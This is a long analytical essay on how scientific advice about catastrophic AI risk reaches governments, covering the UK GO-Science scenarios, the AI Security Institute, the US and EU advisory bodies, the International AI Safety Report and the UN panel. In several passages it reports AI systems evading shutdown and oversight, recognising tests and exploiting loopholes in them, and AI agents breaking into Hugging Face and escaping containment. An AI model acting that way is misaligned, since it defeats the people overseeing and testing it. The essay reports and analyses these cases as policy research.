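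A good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always knows the true probability and one who is identical except for never going below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better, and under another about a trillion. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections could therefore say 1 per cent for an event whose real chance is one in a million, and their record would not show the error. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

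Their objection is political as well as statistical. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification that doesn't rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. Restrictions on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would burden people and companies who benefit from those models.

There are several arguments that governments should not set the numbers aside, even if they are shaky. One is that everybody makes forecasts, and leaving out the number only makes them vaguer. A minister who calls the risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but readers may take the word to mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Another is that changes in an estimate are informative. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 per cent in December 2021 and 70 per cent by 11 February, and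 Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good defence of forecasting in general, but invasions have precedents and forecasts of them can soon be checked, whereas human extinction has no precedent and forecasts of it can't be checked in the same way.

The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), argues that the essay misunderstands Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and does not require a count of past cases. Probability can mean this, but that does not answer the political objection, because a legislator's degree of belief is not by itself a reason for anyone else to accept a costly law.

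The most practically important reply is that if nobody can justify a figure of 10 per cent, nobody can justify one low enough to ignore either, or be confident that restrictions would do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation partly allows for this, because they favour policies that suit a range of estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This resembles Lempert's approach but is stricter. The safeguard in the worked example would fail their test, because at a risk of 0.1 per cent it costs 0.95 more than it saves. Minimising regret means accepting that small waste to avoid a much larger loss. So the disagreement is partly about whether the public should pay for insurance it may not need, and better forecasts would not settle that.

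Whether the safeguard is worth buying also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is 100, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent, so the tournament's median AI expert would buy it and the median superforecaster would not. If the loss were 10,000, the break-even chance would fall to 0.02 per cent, and both would buy. People who fear extinction consider the loss larger still, and conclude that the exact probability hardly matters. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records is strongest for tiny probabilities, because nobody can tell a forecaster who gets them right from one who exaggerates them ten thousandfold. The same calculation could also justify spending heavily on defence against aliens, if the assumed loss were large enough.

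An advocate using these methods with an official could therefore leave out the average p(doom) and explain what the official would have to believe for a measure to be worthwhile. This is easiest for cheap measures that would be useful even if the risk is low, such as reporting rules for serious AI incidents. It is much harder for a long pause in development, because the costs are large and experts disagree about whether a pause would help. Lempert's idea of planning the next step in advance also offers a partial way around the evidence dilemma. A legislature could pass a light rule now and specify in it which test results or incidents would trigger a stricter one. Supporters and opponents would still have to agree on those triggers, which might be as hard as agreeing on the rule itself.

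## Government science advisers and frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Many governments have scientific advisers who tell ministers how seriously to take a warning when the evidence is unclear. British advisers did this for catastrophic risks from AI in 2023, and the government then set up its own institute to test the models. In the United States, President Biden's science council wrote mainly about what AI could do for research, and President Trump later filled the council with technology executives. The European Union created a scientific panel by law but did not appoint its members until June 2026.

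### Advice for the Bletchley Park summit

In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) published discussion papers for it on 25 October, a week before it began. The main paper described what frontier AI could do and the dangers of misuse, social harm and loss of control. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophe from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of its probability are too unreliable to guide policy. An annex, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, covered the near term.

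The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), another annex, looked ahead to 2030. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the paper and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September. It was published with a note that it was not a statement of government policy.

GO-Science wrote five scenarios instead of forecasting a single future because, in its view, numerical forecasts often overestimate or underestimate technical progress and may leave out factors such as law and public attitudes. Its staff chose five uncertainties that would shape the risks: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how well safety measures work, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, in which analysts list the possible states of each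 uncertainty and work out which combinations are plausible. Even with only three states each, five uncertainties would give 243 combinations, so analysts also have to pick a few that differ in useful ways.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Who controls it | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Agents carry out complex tasks on their own | Open-source developers | Cyberattacks, accidents, terrorists seeking bioweapons |
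| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow systems automate many jobs | Large technology companies | Unemployment, poverty, public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems | Companies large and small, open-source developers, authoritarian states | Fraud, voice cloning, political interference |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | One system does almost any cognitive task | One large company, with rivals close behind | Testers cannot tell whether the system is hiding something |
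| AI disappoints | Little more than in 2023 | Large companies, with smaller ones catching up | Errors, disillusionment, weak productivity |

Officials can use a set of scenarios like this to see where a policy would fail. For example, licensing the largest companies might help in the "knife edge" scenario but would do little about open-source developers in other countries. This resembles Lempert's method for decisions under deep uncertainty, except that GO-Science did not go on to compare policies. It left new government measures out of the scenarios so that readers could test their own.

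GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts it spoke to thought governments would have to act to control the risks. That is reasonable in a tool for testing policies, but a minister who took the five scenarios as a sample of likely futures would conclude that AI was bound to go badly. In the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, a longer account of the same work, GO-Science acknowledges that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the summit and may have missed some evidence.

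### What "cannot rule out" told ministers

In a separate part of the paper, GO-Science described three ways existential risk could arise. A system might pursue its goal in a way that harms people and avoid being switched off. One company might gain such a lead that its model ran several essential systems, which then failed together. Or people might gradually become unable to do without systems they did not understand. In each case the model would need some control over important systems, such as weapons or financial systems, and the safeguards would have to fail.

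In the paper, GO-Science expressed its confidence in words instead of numbers. It thought it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable within a few years if developers kept their access to data, computing power, money and skills. It thought it "highly likely" that only a few companies would build them in the near future. It was less direct about catastrophe, finding "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems but adding that many experts thought one "highly unlikely". Later in the paper, it described the threat as a risk of "very low likelihood".

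"Highly unlikely" and "very low likelihood" may not mean the same thing. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly unlikely" means a chance of 10 to 20 per cent, which few people would call very low. In the earlier example, a safeguard was worth buying if the chance of disaster was above 2 per cent. An official who read "highly unlikely" on the analysts' scale would buy it, but one who took "very low likelihood" to mean one in a thousand would not. "Insufficient evidence to rule out" helps even less with the decision, because it fits any probability above zero.

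GO-Science had good reason not to give a number, because the experts it consulted gave estimates of when human-level AI might first arrive that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The National Risk Register did not give a number either. The government uses the register to grade possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, but the 2023 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure that the government describes there but does not grade.

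Newspapers gave this careful wording less prominence. The week before the summit, City AM's *No10* reported on the paper under a headline saying that the prime minister's office could not rule out an existential threat to humanity. The words "highly unlikely" did not appear until the fourth paragraph. The headline also attributed the finding to the prime minister's office, although GO-Science had published it as advice, not policy. Readers of the nutrition brief had likewise dropped its qualifications and remembered a stronger message.

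Officials could do more with the paper's practical details. GO-Science listed five capabilities that would make an existential threat more likely:

- acting autonomously
- evading shutdown or human oversight
- cooperating with other capable systems
- recognising when someone is testing it
- improving itself

It added that there was no agreed way to measure these capabilities. The possible responses it listed included requiring developers to report the training of large models and to carry out safety assessments.

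### From asking experts to testing models

At the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed an international scientific report on the risks. The declaration did not commit anyone to pass laws, but governments that disagreed about much else had publicly accepted that the danger was worth discussing. Diplomats had negotiated the text before the summit, so nobody can isolate the effect of the British papers.

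Sunak had already announced a national AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), the technology secretary's letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee. The summit papers had come out only the day before, so their publication cannot have prompted the decision. GO-Science had been talking to officials for months by then, and its findings may have reached ministers earlier. But the UK government called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" in its foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). ChatGPT seems to have influenced ministers in London, as it did local officials in the United States.

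The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and tests, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the job of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). This separated the people who judge the models from those who promote them, although the institute remained part of the same department. The institute's partners included the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of models the institute would test (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

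GO-Science's paper shows why the government wanted its own testers. GO-Science noted that companies knew more than anyone else about their next models, and that developers ran most of the extensive tests, with limited outside review. It also described AutoGPT, an early program that tried to complete tasks on its own, but had to cite an unverified blog that said the program had built an app, and other users' reports that it often got stuck in a loop. A government with skilled staff and access to the models can run such a program itself.

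Testers can also repeat their work when a new model is released. GO-Science's description of autonomous agents was out of date within three years, and correcting it would have required another paper.

In February 2025 the Labour government, which had taken office in 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers already had departments and budgets for national security, which probably made the institute's findings easier for them to use. As of late 2026, the institute still tests frontier models but has no legal power to demand access to them.

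### The president's council in the United States

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is a group of outside experts who advise the American president. In April 2024, Biden's council published a report on how scientists could use AI. It made recommendations on computing power, data and responsible use in research, but did not include an assessment of catastrophic risk like GO-Science's. The National AI Advisory Committee, a separate body, came closer to the subject by recommending that the government collect reports of harm from AI. Biden's administration did address severe risks, but through his 2023 executive order on AI.

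In January 2025, after returning to office, Trump revoked that order and established a new council. According to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), his new order required members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise" in science, technology, education and innovation. The White House named the first 13 members about 14 months later, in March 2026 (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). The co-chairs are David Sacks, an investor, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

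The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and the heads of Nvidia and AMD, which make the chips that AI companies buy. All but one of the 13 were leading technology executives, and at least nine were billionaires, Scientific American reported. The exception is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The American Institute of Physics called this makeup a striking departure from the councils of the Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden administrations, though it noted that the council can have up to 24 members and that the White House had promised more appointments.

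Several members would stand to lose from any rule that slowed the development of frontier models. They may still take the danger seriously, since some technology executives have warned of it themselves. But an official who received a reassuring report from this council could not easily tell whether it reflected the evidence or the members' interests.

### The European panel and its power to raise an alert

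The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives a scientific panel a legal role in enforcement. The panel's job is to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The Commission's implementing regulation requires objective selection criteria and a public call for candidates.

On 16 June 2025, the European Commission called for experts to join its AI Scientific Panel (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and it announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The first obligations on developers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so the rules were in force for ten months without the panel. Developers faced little risk of penalties in that time because the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

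The panel has 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that no country may have more than three members and that at least 80 per cent must come from the EU and its close European partners. The European Commission's list includes at least one member from every EU country, and 50 of the 60 come from the EU or those partners. The others include Bengio, from Canada.

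The panel can request information and formally alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. This is an unusual power for scientific advisers, who generally have to wait for an official to take an interest. The Commission's accounts of the panel's work up to 25 November 2026 mention no alert.

The AI Act scientific panel has influenced a European Commission investigation. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after gaining the power to enforce them. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that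 improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. The Commission asked how often models had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

This is clear evidence of instrumental use, because the advisers' questions went into an official request to named companies. But it is evidence of only a small effect so far, since asking a question does not make a company change its practices. An alert might have added little, because the incidents were already public and the AI Office was already investigating. An alert would matter more if panel members learned of a danger the office had missed.

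### How the three bodies compare

| | UK AI Security Institute | US president's council | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Test models and research their risks | Advise the president on science and technology | Advise the AI Office and alert it to systemic risks |
| Independence | Part of a government department | Outsiders appointed by the president, mostly technology executives | Outside experts, with published declarations of interest |
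| Access to models | With the companies' agreement | None of its own | Can request information; the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Speed | A week from announcement to launch, using an existing team | About 14 months from order to first members | Almost a year from call for experts to appointment |
| Late 2026 | Still testing models | First 13 members named in March | Two regular meetings and one special one; no reported alert |

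Cash and colleagues proposed judging advice by whether officials find it credible, salient and legitimate, and these bodies differ considerably on that test. The British institute has the strongest claim to credibility because it can observe models directly. The European panel has wide expertise but mostly relies on what companies tell the AI Office. The American council's members understand the industry from the inside, which is an advantage, since GO-Science thought that people inside the companies might be more certain about what the next models would do. But GO-Science also warned that competition for investment was highly likely to influence what industry figures claimed about AI, and that warning applies to most of the council.

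Critics have also accused British advisers of being too close to industry. Of the 50 people whom GO-Science thanked by name for contributing to its paper, 15 worked for technology companies, including 7 at Google DeepMind, though 3 of the 15 also held university posts. The usual defence is that the companies had information nobody else had. GO-Science also told its readers that many people predicting human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it. But disclosing a bias does not correct it, and the institute's tests are a better remedy because its staff do not have to rely on what the companies say.

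Critics who think the membership of such bodies is too narrow can point out that GO-Science thanked no trade union, consumer organisation or civil rights group. GO-Science would presumably reply that it was summarising technical evidence, but it also wrote that AI safety is not only a technical problem. The EU went furthest to meet this objection. Besides the panel, it has an Advisory Forum for industry, civil society and universities. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the forum had elected one co-chair from a civil liberties organisation and another from a Portuguese AI company.

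The panel has members from every EU country, but the University of Cambridge noted that five of them were current or former members of one of its research centres. They include the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Charlotte Stix, who is also among the people GO-Science thanked in 2023. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a sceptical legislator who hears the same warning from London and Brussels should not count it as two independent opinions. The line between the panel and the AI Office is not perfectly clear either. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who is on the list of panel members, is the Commission's Lead Scientific Adviser.

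Some experts told GO-Science that the debate about extinction could draw attention away from more immediate and certain harms. GO-Science largely agreed. It wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient, and that measures against today's harms would often help prepare for later ones. The claim about preparation holds for fraud and cyberattacks but is doubtful for loss of control, because a filter that removes biased answers does not stop a system from evading shutdown. Experts worried about neglect of current harms could also point to the British institute's decision in 2025 not to focus on bias. The European panel has kept both kinds of risk on its agenda, including manipulation, social effects, loss of control and biological weapons.

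GO-Science had an advantage in salience because it was preparing for a summit, and it finished in about six months. The American council has direct access to the president, but advisers chosen for sharing a president's goals may be less likely to bring him unwelcome warnings. The European panel's advice matters most when the AI Office has a case open, and critics worry that the Commission will be slow to act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted an association of small technology companies that called Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silence". But the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, and it sent its first requests four weeks after gaining them.

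Three campaigning organisations also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk's newsletter on the AI Act, published by the Future of Life Institute. Their open letter argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The AI Office already has the legal power to evaluate models, which the British institute lacks, but it would need staff and equipment to use that power well.

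## The International AI Safety Report

British advisers wrote their papers for Bletchley Park mainly for their own ministers. The governments at the summit also wanted a scientific assessment they could all use, and they asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration. Governments that accept the same account of what AI can do may still disagree about policy, but they don't have to settle the facts first.

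Bengio, McDermid and colleagues published the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before one in India. Bengio's team also published two short updates in late 2025.

### Who may change the text

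Just over 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior academics, and to reviewers from charities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers used the comments they found appropriate.

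Governments nominate the members of the report's advisory panel. The panel could give only technical feedback, so no government could remove a sentence it disliked. Bengio has final responsibility for the text. The British government keeps a practical role because staff of its AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

The 2026 advisory panel includes 29 countries, among them China, as well as the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States had a nominee for the 2025 edition but is not listed for 2026, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

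Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report mostly describes the competing views without choosing between them. On jobs, for example, it reports that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others think widespread automation could cut employment and wages. For AI's abilities in 2030, it presents four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than now.

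### What line-by-line approval adds

The IPCC gives governments far more say. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes its procedure. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks the authors from among them. The authors try to reach agreement through repeated discussion rather than voting. If they cannot agree, they can set out the rival interpretations. They express uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent. Governments then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

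Once governments have endorsed an IPCC summary for policymakers, they are not supposed to reopen its contents in climate negotiations. This is the main advantage of approval, since a minister can hardly dismiss a sentence that their own delegation accepted. Nobody can hold a government to the International AI Safety Report in this way. A fixed scale of likelihood terms would have helped the British advisers who called the same threat both "highly unlikely" and of "very low likelihood".

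Line-by-line approval by governments is slow, though. IPCC assessments take five to seven years, and a delegation can hold up the summary for political reasons. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An AI assessment that took five years would describe systems no longer in use. Bengio's team gave up line-by-line approval so that it could publish a report every year.

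### How the wording changed

The editions of 2024, 2025 and 2026 make it possible to follow how the writers' judgement moved on particular risks.

| Edition | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No strong evidence that AI made it easier to obtain dangerous pathogens than the internet already did | Current systems lack the necessary abilities; experts disagree about how plausible it is later |
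| January 2025 | In some tests a system wrote better plans than experts with internet access; one company raised its own risk rating from low to medium | Current systems still lack the abilities; opinions on the next several years run from implausible to likely |
| February 2026 | Several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices | Current systems still lack the abilities, but models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |

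On biological weapons, the International AI Safety Report at first reported a lack of evidence that AI was dangerous and later reported a lack of evidence that it was safe. Some of that shift reflects better models. The rest reflects a change in the burden of proof, because by 2025 AI companies had adopted rules under which they added safeguards unless they could rule out a danger. The report did not claim that anyone had measured how much AI would help a novice, and it noted that it was still hard to tell how much practical obstacles hold people back.

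The central judgement on loss of control is the same in all three editions, but the writers became less confident in the tests behind it. An official who read only the judgement would miss that change. A reassuring test result deserves less weight if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a Transformer interview for the second edition's launch, Bengio said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the previous year.

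### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and others, aims to help policymakers with what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage. The second edition therefore concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, where it considers scientific understanding most limited.

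The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence on AI-generated fake media and on cybersecurity as robust, so a government that delays on these cannot blame a lack of evidence. For dangers that depend on future systems, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. More deepfake cases will strengthen the evidence on current harms but add little to the evidence on these future dangers.

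The report fairly describes the risks of acting too early and of waiting too long, but it doesn't help policymakers judge which mistake is worse, and a minister can quote whichever half suits the occasion. The answer depends partly on whether a government can undo its choice. A government can repeal a poor rule, but once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. That is an argument for settling the rules on open release earlier than, for example, the rules on labelling chatbots, though this would burden researchers and smaller firms that rely on open models.

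The International AI Safety Report reviews incident reporting, among other practices. Such reporting does little by itself to stop an accident, but it produces evidence, which eases the dilemma.

### A long report for people with little time

The second edition has 220 pages, according to Transformer. Few ministers will read all of it, so it includes a one-page list of developments since the last edition, a three-page executive summary and a box of key points at the start of a chapter section. Each section on a risk covers what has changed, what makes the problem difficult for policymakers and what evidence is missing.

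Readers of the short versions can get a different impression from readers of the full report. The full report (Bengio et al.) estimates that AI agents can reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The launch press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), says agents can complete some tasks that would take a programmer multiple hours. Both can be true, probably because the shorter figure is for tasks that agents rarely fail and the longer one is for tasks they sometimes complete. An official who read only the press release would not know about the difference.

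The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. This protects its writers from the charge that they chose the evidence to fit a policy, and it probably made it easier for countries as different as China and the United Kingdom to nominate advisers. It also means that officials who read the report get no proposal to adopt. Weiss thought research leads directly to a decision only when it answers a question somebody is about to settle, and the report isn't written for any particular decision. It does assess a range of safeguards and their limits, which is close to what Pielke expected of an honest broker.

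In the Transformer interview, Bengio separated his role as the report's chair from his view as a researcher, and as a researcher he argued that an international agreement would be in countries' rational interest. He is entitled to both roles, but a sceptical official may still read the report as the work of someone who had already made up his mind.

The bigger problem with the format is that it goes out of date quickly. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and a year passes between full editions. If the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as one study found, it grows between three and eight times in a year. The team introduced shorter updates because, as it argued in an article for Transformer, the field was moving too fast for one annual report. The October update, according to the encyclopedia article *International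 AI Safety Report*, dealt with progress in models that reason step by step, and with new evidence that such models are hard to monitor and control. Two updates in two months are easier to keep current, but they add to the reading of officials who already had no time for the full report.

### Signs of use

Officials can use the report without changing a law, so legislation alone won't show all the ways they have used it. The report's term "evidence dilemma" appears in later policy documents, and experts advising California's governor drew on the report in 2025. This is conceptual use if the report changed how those people saw the problem, but only borrowing if they needed a name for something they already believed.

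The report looks less influential when judged by the summits. Bommasani contrasts speeches by two American vice presidents. At Bletchley Park in 2023, Kamala Harris said that the United States wanted to address the full range of AI risks. In Paris in February 2025, within two weeks of the first full edition's publication, J.D. Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. There had been an election between the two speeches, and no scientific assessment could have offset it. In Kingdon's terms, the report added to the problem stream just as the politics stream turned against it. Before the India summit a year later, Bengio told Transformer that he expected only informal coordination, not treaties.

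The ministers' forewords to the second edition look more like symbolic use, because each minister found support for a policy his government already had. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes about building trust, speeding up adoption and bringing prosperity. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, stresses fair access to data and computing power and includes concentration of power among the report's topics, although the edition has no separate section on it. The forewords may still be useful, because a minister who has signed one will find it awkward to call the report alarmist.

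### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from every region, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
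| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI in general |
| Choice of experts | A bureau of scientists, from outside nominations | Governments nominate advisers, not writers | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
| Governments' say over the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary, with a scientists' veto | Technical comments through their nominees | None; the panel has full discretion |
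| Main reports | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs |

Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, with a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution. The dispute reflects the trade-off between credibility and relevance that Cash and colleagues described.

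The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covers health, education, languages and human rights as well as catastrophic outcomes. Its executive summary adopts the idea of the evidence dilemma, but defines it only as the risk that it will be too late to decide by the time evidence exists. It leaves out the danger of acting too early, which Bengio's other team put first. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but at the launch the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

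The first thematic brief came out on 21 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He argues that all three came together in a real system. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and, more seriously, that current training may lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It separated what the incident showed from what might follow, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

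The brief seems to go well beyond the February edition of Bengio's report, partly because it defines loss of control more broadly. In February, the term meant AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which excludes the break-in because people stopped it. The panel uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and a single escape is evidence of that. The break-in and the change of definition each explain some of the difference between the documents, but an official who read both might think that expert opinion had changed sharply in seven months.

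On the day of the brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. As at Bletchley Park, diplomats had probably settled the text beforehand, so the brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration, though it may have made it easier to defend. Thematic briefs also go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and this one was released in an unedited version to reach leaders while they were in New York. The next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

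### Should a research conference do it instead?

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the second edition, thinks none of this amounts to scientific consensus. He distinguishes producing evidence, bringing it together, and reaching general agreement among experts about what it means. He thinks the International AI Safety Report is the best effort at bringing evidence together, but that nobody is working to reach general agreement. He wants NeurIPS, the largest conference in AI research, to do that. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, so it can claim to include more of the field than a committee can.

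Bommasani suggests trying this cheaply, with a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers, and debates with a survey of participants before and after. He gives two narrow questions as examples. The first is which tests of a model count as the state of the art, a phrase the EU's AI Act uses without settling its meaning. The second is whether the amount of computing used in training is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Policymakers need answers to both, and those answers depend heavily on technical knowledge.

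Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and shapes opinion through peer review. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing out that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about the future can agree on better measurement. His answer on company influence is weaker. Companies fund much of the conference, and their staff attend in large numbers and help run it. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but a rule that works for reviewing one paper may not work for a vote-like survey where a large share of the voters work for the same few companies. He also wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed, and he accepts that parallel attempts at consensus can undermine each other.

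Bommasani concedes that critics of the IPCC think its search for agreement favours expected outcomes that authors can quantify and plays down extreme ones. Experts on AI disagree most about extreme outcomes, so a NeurIPS consensus would probably be useful on tests and thresholds but include little about catastrophe. An official could wrongly take that omission as reassurance.

### False consensus and the choice of experts

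The opposite worry is that a long list of names makes agreement look wider than it is. Supporters have encouraged this impression. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes 96 experts nominated by 30 countries and three international bodies, although governments had nominated only the advisers. Bommasani writes of the "endorsement of 30 nations". The second edition gives the size of its writing team as over 30 people in one passage and over 100 in another, which includes the advisory panel. According to its disclaimer, however, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government.

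The report's best defence against the charge is its list of writers and advisers. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy, is a senior adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. Their presence does not mean that they agree with every page, but they could have objected if the report misrepresented the sceptics. The UN panel's members likewise claim only broad agreement, and they disagree openly. On the day the panel published its brief, The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quoted one member, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". At the same event, Bengio asked people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

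Barral's employer is another ground for criticism. Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology company, although independence from such companies was one of the few things governments had agreed on. The complaint about Bengio's report is that several of its writers work for organisations mainly concerned with the danger of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, though none lists a frontier AI company as an employer. The answer to both complaints is that expertise is scarce, and people who have studied a risk closely tend either to build the technology or to worry about it.

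Like the British and European advisers, the report and the UN panel have some people in common. Bengio and two of the report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, sit on the panel, though most of its 40 members have no such role in the report.

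## Think tanks and the 2023 US executive order on AI

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, think tanks usually make recommendations, and officials looking for a proposal often get it from one. The best-documented case on AI catastrophic risk concerns Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government about any AI model they trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Four months earlier, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had asked Congress for a reporting requirement with the same threshold. In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order. His article started a dispute about whether RAND had acted as a neutral adviser.

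### Three routes into government

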